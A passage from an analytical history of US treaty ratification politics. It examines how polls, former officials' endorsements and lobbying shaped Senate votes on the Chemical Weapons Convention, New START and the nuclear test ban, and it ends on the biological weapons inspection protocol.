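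Opponents answered on April 10 with a poll of 900 Americans by the Luntz Research Companies. The Center for Security Policy said the poll showed "overwhelming public opposition to a flawed Chemical Weapons Convention". Amy Smithson, one of Krepon's two co-authors, pointed out that the same firm had forecast a landslide for Dole in 1996. That forecast is a reason to treat the poll with caution, but it does not explain why two polls six weeks apart reached opposite results.

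The wording of the questions probably explains the difference between the two polls. Moore conceded that most voters would say yes if asked whether they favored a treaty to end the threat of chemical weapons, but he wrote that support fell sharply once people learned how intrusive and costly the inspections could be. The supporters asked about the treaty's purpose, and the title of the opponents' release suggests that the opponents asked about its alleged faults. Both results could be accurate and still reveal little about public opinion of the actual treaty, because most people knew almost nothing about it. Moore also agreed with undecided senators that their constituents did not care much about the treaty.

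An administration official told Parachini that Helms had dropped some of his demands because of the poll's 84 percent figure. That account is secondhand and comes from the other side of the negotiation. But the poll did help make Senate Republicans more afraid of being accused of favoring chemical weapons. John McCain, an Arizona Republican who supported the treaty, said in February that Lott did not want to see them labeled "the group that's in favor of chemical weapons".

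### The opposing coalition in 1997

The opponents tried to protect senators from that label. In March, Republican leaders introduced the Chemical and Biological Weapons Threat Reduction Act, and the Senate passed it 53 to 44 a week before the treaty vote. Moore promised senators that voting for it would "immunize" them against the accusation that they favored poison gas. Lugar objected that the bill's bans would apply only inside the United States and would not destroy any foreign weapons.

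Voting for the bill gave senators political cover to oppose the treaty, or let them support the treaty while staying on better terms with the party's leaders. Since only 26 senators opposed the treaty, at least 27 of the bill's 53 supporters must have voted for both.

Helms used his committee's hearings to put the best-known opponents first. On April 8 Weinberger, Donald Rumsfeld and James Schlesinger, all former defense secretaries, testified against the treaty. Cheney sent a letter calling it "ineffective, unverifiable, and unenforceable" (Pitts, 1997, *Schlesinger, Weinberger, Rumsfeld urge a "no" vote*). Supporters often had to testify late in the day, when reporters had begun to leave. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1997) also printed a collection of the Center for Security Policy's papers in its hearing record.

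Citizens' groups also opposed the treaty. In the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Citizens' Letter on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997), conservative organizations that said they represented hundreds of thousands of people told senators that the treaty threatened the Fourth and Fifth Amendments, which protect Americans against unreasonable searches and the seizure of property. The center's more combative *Defeat the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997) began by asking, "Did we elect a Republican Senate last November or didn't we?" and warned that foreign inspectors could enter private homes without a warrant.

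To answer the constitutional argument, Parachini's staff and several professors organized a letter from lawyers and legal scholars. Aides on the Senate Judiciary Committee said the letter had dissuaded Helms from holding more hearings on it. The White House then accepted a condition requiring search warrants when a company refused an inspection, which addressed the most alarming part of the argument.

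The appeal to party loyalty was harder to answer because it did not depend on what the treaty said. Conservatives acted on it after the vote. The prominent activist Paul Weyrich told Lott in an open letter that their friendship was over, and predicted that talk radio would end Lott's hopes of becoming president. The National Center for Public Policy Research handed out buttons reading "Lott for Sale". Powell's endorsement could help a Republican explain a yes vote to ordinary voters, but it gave little protection against attacks from activists like Weyrich.

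### How Dole changed his mind

Dole's endorsement gave Republicans better political protection, since he had led their party in the Senate and run for president. It began with Edward Rowny, a retired Army general who had negotiated with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons. Rowny had signed Weinberger's letter against the treaty in September but testified for it on April 9. According to Joseph Biden, Rowny then ran into Dole in the Watergate Hotel coffee shop and pressed him to hear the case again. Dole agreed, and Robert Bell, a White House aide, briefed him.

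In the second hour of the floor debate on April 23, McCain interrupted to tell the Senate that Dole was about to announce his support. "If I were presently in the Senate, I would vote for ratification," Dole said at the White House, crediting the 28 conditions for his support.

Biden's story and Dole's explanation are compatible. Rowny may have got Dole to listen, while the conditions gave Dole a respectable reason to change his position. Richard Perle, a former Reagan official who opposed the treaty, thought the conditions "not worth the paper they are written on". But even if they were mainly an excuse, Dole needed the political cover they provided.

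Dole spoke while he could still affect the result. The White House considered eight Republicans safe and counted 11 more as leaning toward the treaty, 12 as undecided and 10 as leaning against. The treaty needed 22 Republican votes, three more than the safe senators and those leaning toward it could provide. At least 10 of the 29 Republicans who finally supported it must have been undecided or leaning against.

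Those ten had more than Dole's statement to consider. That night Clinton sent Lott his letter about possible withdrawal from the treaty, and the next afternoon Lott announced he would vote yes. Several Republicans had told Clinton they were waiting for Lott. But after the first attempt to add a crippling condition failed, Lott predicted a vote of 72 to 28, two votes off the final count, so most of them had probably decided before he announced his own vote.

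### Who won the vote

Newspapers the next day described a contest among Clinton, Lott and Helms. The bargaining supports this view, since those three men settled when the treaty would reach the floor and on what terms. Krepon and colleagues disagree about Lott's role. Krepon calls Clinton's energy and skill decisive and thinks the treaty would probably have failed without Lott's support. Smithson thinks Lott had very little influence over the final vote. Several senators said Lott had not lobbied them, and conservatives were furious because he had not tried to swing enough votes to defeat the treaty.

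Smithson gives most of the credit to Lugar and McCain. Lugar wrote seventeen letters to his colleagues about the treaty, and she says his work won over several senators who were not moderates. Biden told the Senate that without the two Republicans "we would not have passed this", although he was thanking allies after a victory and may have overstated their role. Smithson ranks second the chemical industry and the retired commanders, whose views Republican offices were following closely in the last days. She ranks the poll and the faxes lower.

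Parachini acknowledges that the leaders mattered, and his later article calls the endorsements by Dole and Lott essential. But he argues that the press overlooked months of work by outside groups, which made voting no politically riskier and gave the president reason to spend time on the treaty.

Both authors had worked in the campaign and had a stake in their conclusions. Smithson had gone from office to office on Capitol Hill answering questions about the treaty, and she credits a senator with winning by knowing the details. Parachini had run the Poison Gas Task Force, and he argues that foundations should have given such groups more money. Both rely heavily on private conversations with unnamed aides and officials.

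Moore, who opposed the treaty, provides some support for Parachini. He had talked to undecided senators and summarized the reasons they gave for leaning toward yes. Some wanted to get "the arms control establishment off my back", and others feared that critics would accuse them of favoring poison gas. The wording is Moore's, and he may have wanted to portray the senators as victims of pressure. But he had no motive to flatter the treaty's supporters, and he was describing the kind of pressure they had tried to create.

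Parachini's claim about the White House is harder to accept in full. He says that some of Clinton's political advisers still doubted in early March that the treaty was worth a major effort, and that the editorials and the poll helped persuade them. But officials had approved their campaign plan in December, and Clinton had asked for the treaty in his State of the Union address on February 4, more than three weeks before Lugar released the poll. The outside groups may have kept the advisers from losing interest, but the deadline had already forced the president to act.

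## Former officials and retired commanders in the New START campaign

New START allowed inspections of military bases but not private factories, so its supporters in 2010 had no counterpart to the Chemical Manufacturers Association. They relied mainly on retired commanders and former officials, many of them Republicans. All six living Republican former secretaries of state backed the treaty, but two-thirds of the Republican senators who voted opposed it.

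### The endorsements in order

| Date in 2010 | Endorsers | Form |
|---|---|---|
| April 29 | James Schlesinger and William Perry, former defense secretaries | Senate testimony |
| May 19 to June 10 | James Baker, Henry Kissinger, Brent Scowcroft, Stephen Hadley | Senate testimony |
| June 24 | 30 former officials of both parties | Statement from the Partnership for a Secure America |
| July 14 | Seven former commanders of US nuclear forces | Letter to four senators |
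| July 19 | More than 30 retired officers and former officials | Launch of the Consensus for American Security |
| December 2 | Five Republican former secretaries of state | Newspaper article |
| December 7 | Condoleezza Rice, the sixth | Newspaper article, with caveats |
| December 8 | Former president George H. W. Bush | One-sentence statement |

Warren Rudman, a former Republican senator, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, founded the Partnership for a Secure America. Media Matters' *Bolton falsely suggests New START lacks GOP support* lists the 30 signers of the Partnership's June statement. The signers included seven former Republican senators, among them Nancy Kassebaum, who had also campaigned for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

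In a letter quoted in Global Zero's *U.S. Military and National Security Leaders Support New START* (2020), the seven retired commanders wrote that they had led Strategic Air Command or its successor, US Strategic Command, and had advised presidents from Ronald Reagan to George W. Bush. They could judge from experience whether 1,550 deployed warheads were enough to deter an attack, so their letter was more informative than a general statement that the treaty was good for the country.

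The American Security Project, a Washington research group, set up the Consensus for American Security, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *"Consensus for American Security" Supports New START* (2010). On September 28, 2010, the group sent Senate leaders a letter with 43 signers asking for a vote by the end of the year. Many of the signers had served Democratic presidents, so senators expected their support. Merrill McPeak, the former Air Force chief who had changed sides on the Chemical Weapons Convention, was a less predictable signer.

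Fewer people had independently judged the treaty than the number of endorsements suggests, because some endorsed it more than once. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, signed the June statement, wrote to the leaders of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in July, joined the Consensus and helped write the December article. Of his four co-authors, Baker, Kissinger and Colin Powell had already spoken in the treaty's favor by the end of June, so only Lawrence Eagleburger's support was new.

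The December article was more useful as political cover. In *The Republican Case for Ratifying New START*, published in The Washington Post, the five secretaries presented the treaty as a continuation of work by Richard Nixon, Reagan and both Bushes. They also praised Jon Kyl, the Arizona Republican who led his party's negotiations, for getting more money for nuclear weapons facilities. But they took no position on when the Senate should vote, so a Republican could put the treaty off until the new year without contradicting them.

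In the Council for Livable World's *New Start Treaty* (2010), a campaigner for the treaty credited the administration and Senators John Kerry and Richard Lugar with persuading some Republican former officials to speak up for it.

### Why Schlesinger counted for more than most

James Schlesinger, defense secretary under Nixon and Gerald Ford, was not a habitual supporter of arms control. He had testified against the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and two years later he and Kyl defeated the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty almost by themselves, according to the Council for a Livable World's *Big Day for New START agreement* (2010). The council had lobbied for the test ban and may have exaggerated the two men's role.

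By contrast, Shultz and Kissinger had been calling for a world without nuclear weapons since 2007, so a skeptical senator could learn less from their support than from Schlesinger's.

Schlesinger also addressed Republicans' doubts about the treaty. He said its inspections were weaker than those under START I, the 1991 treaty it replaced, but still adequate, and that the new treaty did not seriously limit missile defense. His prepared statement called the permitted number of weapons adequate, "though barely so", but he dropped those words at the hearing, according to notes by John Isaacs, the council's lobbyist.

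Johnny Isakson, a Georgia Republican, asked about tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range arms that New START did not cover. One official commission estimated that Russia had about 3,800 of them and the United States fewer than 500. Schlesinger and Perry both told him that the United States would have to ratify New START before it could address tactical weapons. Their answer turned a common objection to the treaty into a reason to vote for it. Isakson supported the treaty in committee that September.

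Schlesinger called ratification "obligatory" because rejecting a signed treaty would weaken American influence over the spread of nuclear weapons. A senator could accept that and still think the treaty a poor bargain. Schlesinger did not persuade his old ally Kyl, who voted against ratification after getting the administration to add $14 billion to its spending plan for the weapons complex.

### Churches and newspapers

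Religious groups and newspapers mostly repeated arguments that the generals and former secretaries had already made. More than fifty Christian leaders, including the editor in chief of *Christianity Today*, signed a letter that The Hill published as *The Senate has a moral imperative to ratify New START*. They quoted the Bible but also listed Kissinger, Shultz, Rice, Powell and Baker as supporters. Evangelical signers could reach conservative voters who would have ignored a peace group.

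Supporters aimed some of this work at particular senators. Before the committee vote, the pastor Tyler Wigg-Stevenson used Nashville's main newspaper to urge Bob Corker of Tennessee to lead his fellow Republicans toward the treaty. The Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that pays for arms control work, financed the pastor's organization, as the fund acknowledges in *Tennessean Runs Editorial, Op-ed Urging Sen. Corker to Vote for New START*.

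The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Endorsements of New START* (2010) quotes 14 favorable editorials from that November, published in 11 states with Republican senators. In those states, 8 of the 15 Republican senators who voted supported the treaty, compared with 5 of 24 elsewhere. This difference does not show that the editorials changed votes, because campaigners had good reason to collect editorials from states whose senators seemed open to persuasion.

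Comparing senators from the same state is fairer, because the same newspapers covered them. Utah's two largest papers urged a prompt vote, and Bob Bennett voted yes while Orrin Hatch voted no. In Georgia, the Atlanta paper had attacked Republican delay. According to Senate Press' *55 Georgia Legislators Urge Ratification of New START Treaty* (2010), 55 state legislators also wrote to both senators. Isakson voted yes, but Saxby Chambliss voted no.

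### The opposing coalition of 2010

Mitt Romney, who had sought the Republican presidential nomination in 2008 and would win it in 2012, came out against the treaty on July 6. In *Romney*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Carafano (2010) called him "the biggest gun so far" among the treaty's critics. Most Republican senators had not yet taken a position.

Romney (2010) argued in *Obama's worst foreign-policy mistake* that the treaty endangered missile defense. The treaty's preamble linked offensive and defensive weapons, and Russia had said it might withdraw if American defenses grew too strong. Romney wrote that the United States would therefore need Russia's permission to expand its missile defenses if it wanted to keep the limits on Russian weapons.

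Supporters replied that the preamble limited nothing, as Brookings' *New START Is No Mistake* explains. The treaty restricted missile defense only by banning interceptors in converted missile silos or on missile submarines. The five secretaries wrote that commanders did not want to put them there anyway, because new launchers would be cheaper and work better.

This answered the legal objection but not the political one. According to the Congressional Record, Mark Kirk, an Illinois Republican, feared that a president might slow work on defenses against Iran to keep Russia in the treaty. Former officials could not promise how a future president would behave. Obama wrote to the Senate on December 18 that he would deploy all four planned stages of a European missile defense system, and the Senate added a condition requiring him to tell Russia that American missile defense work would continue.

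Critics of the treaty's verification rules compared them with those of START I. Kirk complained that American monitors would lose their permanent post at a Russian missile plant and receive less flight-test data. With 18 inspections a year, he said, it would take more than 40 years to check all 800 Russian launchers.

But inspectors do not need to check every missile to deter cheating. Kirk said that ten missiles a year would be open to inspection. If Russia had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), and twenty checks over two years would have an 88 percent chance. This assumes that Russia could not hide the extra warheads during the day's notice it received. Supporters argued more simply that START I had expired in December 2009, so rejecting the new treaty would leave the United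 States with no inspections.

John Bolton, an arms control official under George W. Bush, objected that the United States would have to dismantle launchers while Russia would not. He and Paula DeSutter, another former Bush official, wrote an October article stressing how many Republicans on the Foreign Relations Committee had voted against the treaty or supported it only with reservations.

Heritage Action for America, the Heritage Foundation's lobbying arm, took these objections to voters. It started a petition and in November sent mail to ten states, including Arizona, Kentucky and Tennessee, asking people to call their senators. In a press release, Heritage Action claimed that the treaty "put Russia's military interests ahead of our own" and said that thousands of activists had contacted Senate offices. In the Federation of American Scientists' *START in a Lame Duck*, a supporter of the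 treaty marveled that Heritage had even targeted Kyl's home state.

When Heritage Action launched the petition, its chief executive, Michael Needham, complained of "an inside-the-beltway debate dominated by special interests", according to The New Republic. For anyone who accepted that view, endorsements from a long list of former secretaries of state were a reason to distrust the treaty.

Senators who opposed the treaty also cited experts. On December 16 Roger Wicker of Mississippi cited Bolton and Stephen Rademaker, both former Bush officials, and James Woolsey, Bill Clinton's former CIA director. He began with an article by Rice, who favored ratification but wanted assurances on missile defense and weapons spending. Five days later George Voinovich of Ohio quoted the same article as a reason to vote yes.

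### What the Republican supporters said

Thirteen Republicans voted for the treaty. Nine of them gave these reasons:

| Senator | Declared support | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Lugar | March 26 | Inspections; relations with Moscow |
| Olympia Snowe | December 10 | More predictable relations with Russia |
| Susan Collins | December 10 | A promise to seek talks on tactical weapons; the support of Bush, Powell and other former officials |
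| Thad Cochran | December 16, by letter | Support for both the treaty and weapons spending |
| Lamar Alexander | December 16, by letter | Weapons spending; inspections; six Republican former secretaries of state |
| Scott Brown | December 20 | National security, after his own review |
| George Voinovich | December 20 | Support from eastern European allies, former secretaries and commanders |
| Bob Corker | December 21 | Weapons spending; missile defense; inspections; the serving chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
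| Johnny Isakson | December 21 | Conditions on weapons spending and missile defense |

The others were Bob Bennett, Judd Gregg, Lisa Murkowski and Mike Johanns. All but Johanns had signaled support by December 21, according to a diary of the debate by Isaacs and Reif, two campaigners for the treaty. That day the Senate voted 67 to 28 to limit debate.

Lugar announced his support before the presidents had signed the treaty, so he needed no persuading. Among the other twelve, Voinovich's case is the best evidence that former officials mattered. He voiced serious doubts on November 17, and Heritage Action praised him for them. He then consulted Powell, Rice and Madeleine Albright, Clinton's secretary of state, and kept hearing that the Senate should approve the treaty. In his floor speech Voinovich also cited the article by the five secretaries and the seven commanders' letter.

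But his main worry was that better relations with Moscow might hurt the eastern European countries he had helped bring into NATO. The president of Latvia telephoned to urge a yes vote, and Bulgaria's ambassador wrote to him. Those countries had the most to fear from Russia, so their support addressed his worry more directly than a retired American general could.

Alexander (2010), in *New START Treaty*, cited the six secretaries' support as one of his reasons for supporting the treaty and had their statements printed in the record. He particularly needed political cover because he was the third-ranking Republican and the top two opposed the treaty. He spoke the day after Obama promised in writing to request the weapons money, some of which would go to Tennessee. The *Knoxville News Sentinel* had called ratification important for the future of the nuclear weapons plant at nearby Oak Ridge.

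Collins sought advice from Scowcroft, who had been national security adviser to two Republican presidents, and met religious leaders and military veterans from Maine. On December 3, the day after the secretaries' article, she wrote that she still could not support the treaty without a plan for tactical weapons. Defense Secretary Robert Gates and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton replied that they would pursue talks, which Russia would probably refuse if New START failed. By the time she declared her support a week later, she also had Bush's one-sentence endorsement. The Congressional Record shows that she ended her floor speech by reading it out.

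Most of the announcements came soon after White House promises, not after the endorsements. Only Snowe and Collins announced their support in the ten days after the secretaries' article. Corker had predicted in October that Republican support would depend on weapons spending and on what the intelligence showed about Russia, according to Ploughshares' *Corker Details Support for New START* (2010). After the vote he boasted that the treaty could be called the "Nuclear Modernization and Missile Defense Act of 2010."

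The timing of senators' announcements may understate the former officials' influence. A senator who has privately decided to vote yes can gain by staying silent until the White House concedes more. Corker and Isakson had already supported the treaty in committee, after the spring and summer endorsements but before the final promises. The former officials may have made Republicans willing to bargain, while the concessions determined when those senators announced their decisions.

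Alexander, Collins and Voinovich relied most openly on former officials. If all three had voted no, the treaty would still have passed by 68 to 29, three votes more than it needed. The former officials could have been decisive only if they also influenced senators who did not say so, or if losing those three would have led others to vote no.

### Why most Republicans voted no

| Treaty | Republicans voting yes | Republicans voting | Share |
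|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban | 25 | 33 | 76% |
| 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention | 29 | 55 | 53% |
| 2010 New START | 13 | 39 | 33% |

The smaller share in 2010 is striking because the endorsers were more united than in 1997, when three former defense secretaries testified against the Chemical Weapons Convention. Opponents of New START had no one of similar rank. New START was also a modest treaty. In the 1990s the Senate approved START I and START II, which both called for deeper cuts, by 93 to 6 and 87 to 4. However, Republicans were then voting on treaties signed by a president of their own party, George H. W. Bush.

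Some opponents had substantive reasons. Charles Grassley of Iowa, who had supported START I, argued in *Vote Against the New START Treaty* (Grassley, 2010) that the new treaty had weaker verification than START I and required more of the United States than of Russia. An endorsement may not persuade a senator who has studied the text and disagrees with it. But concerns about verification do not explain why Republican support was so much lower than it was for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, since chemical weapons are far easier to hide than missile silos.

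The former officials also had little power over a senator's career. Kissinger had left office in 1977 and Shultz in 1989, and neither could do much for a Republican facing a conservative primary challenger. But Heritage Action could send mail to that senator's voters. Tom Daschle, a former Senate Democratic leader, thought Heritage's campaign "serious enough to silence some Republican senators", according to The Moscow Times (2010). Daschle supported the treaty, so he may have preferred to attribute the senators' silence to pressure rather than conviction.

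Republican senators who were leaving office, and so no longer had to face primary voters, were more likely to support the treaty. Three of the four departing Republicans who voted, Bennett, Gregg and Voinovich, voted yes, compared with 10 of the other 35. Four senators are too few to prove anything, but the pattern fits the idea that fear of primary voters outweighed the reassurance of party elders.

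Republican senators also lacked an endorsement from their party's current leaders. In 1997 Bob Dole, the most recent Republican presidential nominee, dropped his opposition to the Chemical Weapons Convention and endorsed it on the first day of debate. In 2010 the most recent nominee, John McCain, voted to take up New START but then voted against it. Romney had been attacking the treaty since July, and Kyl and the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, announced their opposition three days before the final vote.

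The support of former secretaries of state seems to have won fewer Republican votes in 2010 than similar support did in 1997. Three votes on different treaties cannot show how much of the decline was due to the endorsers and how much to sharper conflict between the parties. The endorsements still had some value, since senators such as Alexander and Voinovich would have found the treaty much harder to support if Kissinger, Baker and Powell had opposed it.

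The majority was also fragile. Republicans were due to gain five seats in January, and three of the treaty's 13 Republican supporters were leaving. If every Democrat and the ten remaining Republican supporters had voted yes in the new Senate, the treaty would have had 63 votes, four fewer than it needed. Its backers would have had to win over newcomers, but ten senators-elect had opposed it, according to Heritage Action (2012).

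### The appeals of 2026

New START expired on February 5, 2026. That day, 23 former officials and experts from the United States, Europe and Russia warned of unconstrained nuclear competition, according to the Arms Control Association's *Joint Statement from High-Ranking Former Officials and Nuclear Experts Across the Globe* (2026). In *Statement on the Expiration of New START* (2026), from the advocacy group Foreign Policy for America (FP4A), Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty, argued that the United States should hold Russia to the treaty's limits for at least another year while preparing for China's growing arsenal.

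These appeals had no apparent effect. They came too late to prevent the treaty from expiring. That day, news outlets reported that the two governments were discussing a temporary arrangement to keep observing the limits, but those talks had begun before the statements came out.

The appeals also lacked the Republicans who had supported the treaty in 2010. Four of the five secretaries who wrote the December article had died, as had Schlesinger. Gottemoeller and Thomas Countryman, another former official who spoke out, had held their most senior arms control posts under Obama, so a Republican White House could have predicted their views.

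In 2010 former officials could offer political cover to a dozen wavering senators, but in 2026 no Senate vote was pending and the decision belonged to President Trump. Former commanders and officials had faced the same difficulty in 2020, when they urged Trump to extend the treaty for five years, as its terms allowed. He left office without doing so, and Joe Biden agreed to the extension with Russia within weeks of replacing him.

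## Endorsed treaties that failed and organised opposition that won

The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on October 13, 1999. The treaty's opponents included people as prominent as the former commanders and secretaries of state who endorsed New START in 2010, whereas New START's opponents had nobody of that stature. The vote was 48 in favor and 51 against, with Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, answering "present". The U.S. State Department reported that the treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed.

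Four other agreements with influential supporters at home or abroad failed over the next twenty years: an inspection protocol for biological weapons, the Law of the Sea Convention, a convention on the rights of people with disabilities, and the Arms Trade Treaty. Only the disabilities convention reached a Senate floor vote.

### Rival experts on the nuclear test ban

The Senate that rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999 closely resembled the one that had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention two and a half years earlier. Trent Lott still led the majority and Jesse Helms still chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. Democrats again held 45 seats, so Bill Clinton needed at least 22 Republican votes. He won four, compared with 29 in 1997.

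| | For the test ban | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chairmen of the Joint Chiefs | The serving chairman and four former ones | Two former ones |
| Defense secretaries | The serving one, William Cohen | Six former ones |
| Scientists | 32 Nobel laureates in physics | Retired officials of a nuclear weapons laboratory |
| Newspaper editorials | More than 120 | Fewer than 10 |

The public also supported the test ban. In June 1999, the two polling firms that had worked together on the chemical treaty found that 82 percent of Americans, including 80 percent of Republicans, wanted it ratified, according to Cerniello's *White House, Key Senators Intensify Push for CTBT*.

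The treaty had much less support among Republicans in office. The U.S. State Department's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999), a fact sheet listing endorsements, has a section on Republicans that quotes only two sitting senators, Arlen Specter and James Jeffords. It also quotes Dwight Eisenhower from 1961, John Danforth from 1985 and Nancy Kassebaum from 1990, none of whom was talking about this treaty.

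On October 6, six former defense secretaries urged the Senate to reject the test ban in a letter the Washington Times published as *Former Defense Chiefs Oppose Pact* (1999). They included James Schlesinger, Caspar Weinberger, Donald Rumsfeld and Dick Cheney, who had all opposed the chemical treaty. Helms told a hearing that four former CIA directors also opposed the test ban, according to a transcript from the Federation of American Scientists. Two of the four, James Woolsey and John Deutch, had served under Clinton, so their opposition was more informative than Weinberger's.

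### Whether old warheads would still work

The main dispute was technical. The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and was checking its warheads with laboratory experiments and computer simulations under the Stockpile Stewardship program. The treaty would have made the halt permanent.

The six secretaries argued that confidence in the weapons would decline over the decades. A warhead has thousands of parts, and its radioactive material decays and changes the materials around it. Designers had expected warheads to last about 20 years. New suppliers and processes would introduce unknown defects into replacement parts, and engineers could not test the results. The secretaries recalled that the Navy had not tested its torpedoes adequately before the Second World War, and that many then passed harmlessly under enemy ships.

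They also cited a 1993 presidential report, which found that about a third of the warhead designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to resolve problems after deployment. Daryl Kimball, who ran the coalition campaigning for the treaty, replied in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* that nuclear tests had revealed fewer than 1 percent of some 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993. Technicians had found the rest mainly by taking sample weapons apart.

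The two figures count different things, so both could be right. One percent of 830 is about eight defects, but a single serious defect in a warhead can affect every other warhead of its design. Engineers may also need a test to check a repair, even if they found the defect another way.

Senators also disagreed about whether monitors could detect cheating. Jon Kyl of Arizona, who led the opposition, told the Senate that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. He said this could weaken the signal by a factor of 70, so that a 1,000-ton explosion would look like one of about 14 tons (Congressional Record, 1999). Kimball maintained that monitors could pick up explosions of one ton or less, and that tests below a few hundred tons were too small to check an advanced weapon. But detecting a tremor does not prove that it came from a nuclear bomb. Paul Robinson,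 director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, doubted that monitors would ever identify the smallest tests.

Robinson and the directors of the other two weapons laboratories were important witnesses because their staff would have to maintain the warheads under the treaty. Their position was roughly that of the chemical companies in 1997, but they endorsed the test ban much more cautiously. In February 1998 they had said they were confident that the country could maintain its deterrent without testing. *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions* (Ellis, 1999) reports that they told a hearing on October 7, 1999, that more would be known in five to ten years. John Browne of Los Alamos repeated that he was confident, but warned that the reliability of the weapons "cannot be taken for granted" under a test ban.

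The next day the directors reaffirmed their confidence in a letter. By then opponents could point to a New York Times headline, "Experts Say Test Ban Could Impair Nuclear Arms Safety", which a senator cited in the floor debate recorded in the Congressional Record. Kimball suspected that the laboratories stressed the difficulties partly to protect their budgets, but whatever their motive, doubts from expected supporters were especially damaging.

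Later research favored the treaty's supporters. Schlesinger had told senators that, by one laboratory's estimate, the plutonium cores of some weapons would last 35 years. *Learning From the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kimball, 2009) reports that in 2006 the government announced that most cores would last at least 85 years. In 2009 George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, said Republicans might have been right to vote against the treaty in 1999 but would be right to vote for it now. Barack Obama promised that year to seek Senate approval but never obtained a vote.

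### The opponents' quiet count

Helms had refused to take up the test ban until Clinton submitted two unrelated agreements, on climate change and missile defense. Many people on both sides put off preparing because they assumed the treaty would stay in his committee, but Kyl started early. Matthew Rees's Washington Examiner article *The Right Thing for Our Country*, written just after the vote, describes how Kyl prepared.

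In April 1999 Kyl learned that an international conference on the treaty would meet that autumn, and he expected the White House to build a campaign around it. He recruited Paul Coverdell, a Georgia Republican, and together they asked their colleagues privately how they would vote.

| Date in 1999 | Senators firmly against the treaty |
|---|---|
| June | About 30 |
| Mid-September | 34 |
| End of September | 44 |
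| October 13 | 51 |

Over the summer the two men prepared briefing books and found former officials to answer senators' questions. Schlesinger was the most effective of these officials. He spoke at a lunch for Republican senators on September 21 and then briefed small groups. When Susan Collins of Maine wavered, he met her alone for half an hour, and she voted no. Lott said that Schlesinger "had the greatest impact on me." Schlesinger's later support for New START surprised people because of his role in this campaign.

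Thirty-four senators could defeat the treaty, but Lott and Helms wanted at least 40 before they allowed a vote. Helms remembered that some opponents of the chemical treaty had given in to White House pressure in 1997.

The treaty's supporters did not know about the count. In July all 45 Democratic senators had signed a letter demanding hearings, and Byron Dorgan of North Dakota later threatened to sit on the Senate floor "like a potted plant" until Republicans scheduled a debate. On September 22 Democratic leaders and Clinton's national security adviser discussed whether Lott might suddenly call a vote and thought it unlikely. They went ahead with a resolution asking for a vote by the end of the following March.

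Lott replied on September 29 by proposing a vote by October 7, after ten hours of debate. Democrats negotiated for more time and on October 1 accepted 22 hours of debate and a vote as early as October 12. They feared that if they refused, the treaty would not come up again before mid-2001. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, also expected some Republicans to help work out revisions, as they had in 1997.

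The White House began its main effort in the week of October 4. General Hugh Shelton, the serving chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified for the treaty that week, and the Nobel laureates published their letter, but 44 senators had already committed to voting no. The four former chairmen had endorsed the treaty in January 1998, and the White House had done little with their support in the twenty months since.

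On October 7 Richard Lugar, who had done as much as any senator to pass the chemical treaty, announced that he would vote no. Olympia Snowe and Judd Gregg also voted no, according to the Congressional Record, although Kimball had counted them in 1998 among the Republicans asking for prompt hearings.

### Whether more time would have saved the test ban

By October 12, 62 senators had signed a letter asking to put off the vote until the next Congress. But Lott could not change the schedule without unanimous consent, and Kyl, Helms and three other senators told him they would object. The next day 51 senators voted against the treaty, at least 13 of whom must have signed the letter.

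Kyl's allies refused to delay the vote because they thought doing so would let Clinton claim that he had saved the treaty. They also argued that a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose while ratification is pending, so a delay would keep the United States bound not to test. Clinton telephoned Lott to ask for a delay only two hours before the vote.

Kimball blames the short notice for much of the defeat. Lugar also complained that the schedule reduced "a process that normally would take many months" to a few days. Kyl rejected this in *Why the Senate Rejected the CTBT and the Implications of its Demise* (2000), a speech at the Carnegie Endowment. He said that three committees had heard more than 30 witnesses and that the Senate had debated the test ban for longer than the chemical weapons treaty. Any senator could have blocked the schedule, but none did.

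The 44 senators made their commitments before Lott offered a vote, so the short notice cannot explain them. But it left the White House little time to change the senators' minds or negotiate conditions. Lott and Helms evidently thought opponents might waver if they had longer. More time would probably have made the result closer, but Clinton would still have needed to win back at least 11 of the 44, and he had lost Lugar, his best Republican ally.

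Personal and party conflict made this harder. The Senate had tried Clinton on impeachment charges earlier that year. In the Arms Control Association's *Damage Assessment*, the arms control lobbyist John Isaacs said Lott had handled the treaty the way he handled the budget or gun control, by uniting his party against a Democratic president.

The 82 percent support in the polls did little to help the treaty and may even have hastened its defeat. Of the 17 Republican senators facing reelection in 2000, all but Jeffords told Kyl and Coverdell they would be glad to see the treaty defeated in 1999 so that it would not become a campaign issue. The Pew Research Center's *Senate Test Ban Vote Little Noticed, Less Understood* (1999) found within a week of the vote that only 49 percent of Americans were aware of it. The public disapproved of the rejection by 47 percent to 26 percent, but Republicans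 split evenly, at 37 percent each.

### What drug companies feared from biological inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add them, and in March 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise text. The United States rejected it on July 25. It was the only country at the talks that did not support the protocol, according to an official quoted by the Arms Control Association. The Senate had no part in the decision because the president never signed the protocol.

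The protocol had three main elements. Governments would declare each year which plants could make either weapons or peaceful products. A country that suspected a violation could request a challenge investigation. Inspectors could visit without any accusation, either to check that declared plants were operating openly or to clear up questions about a declaration.

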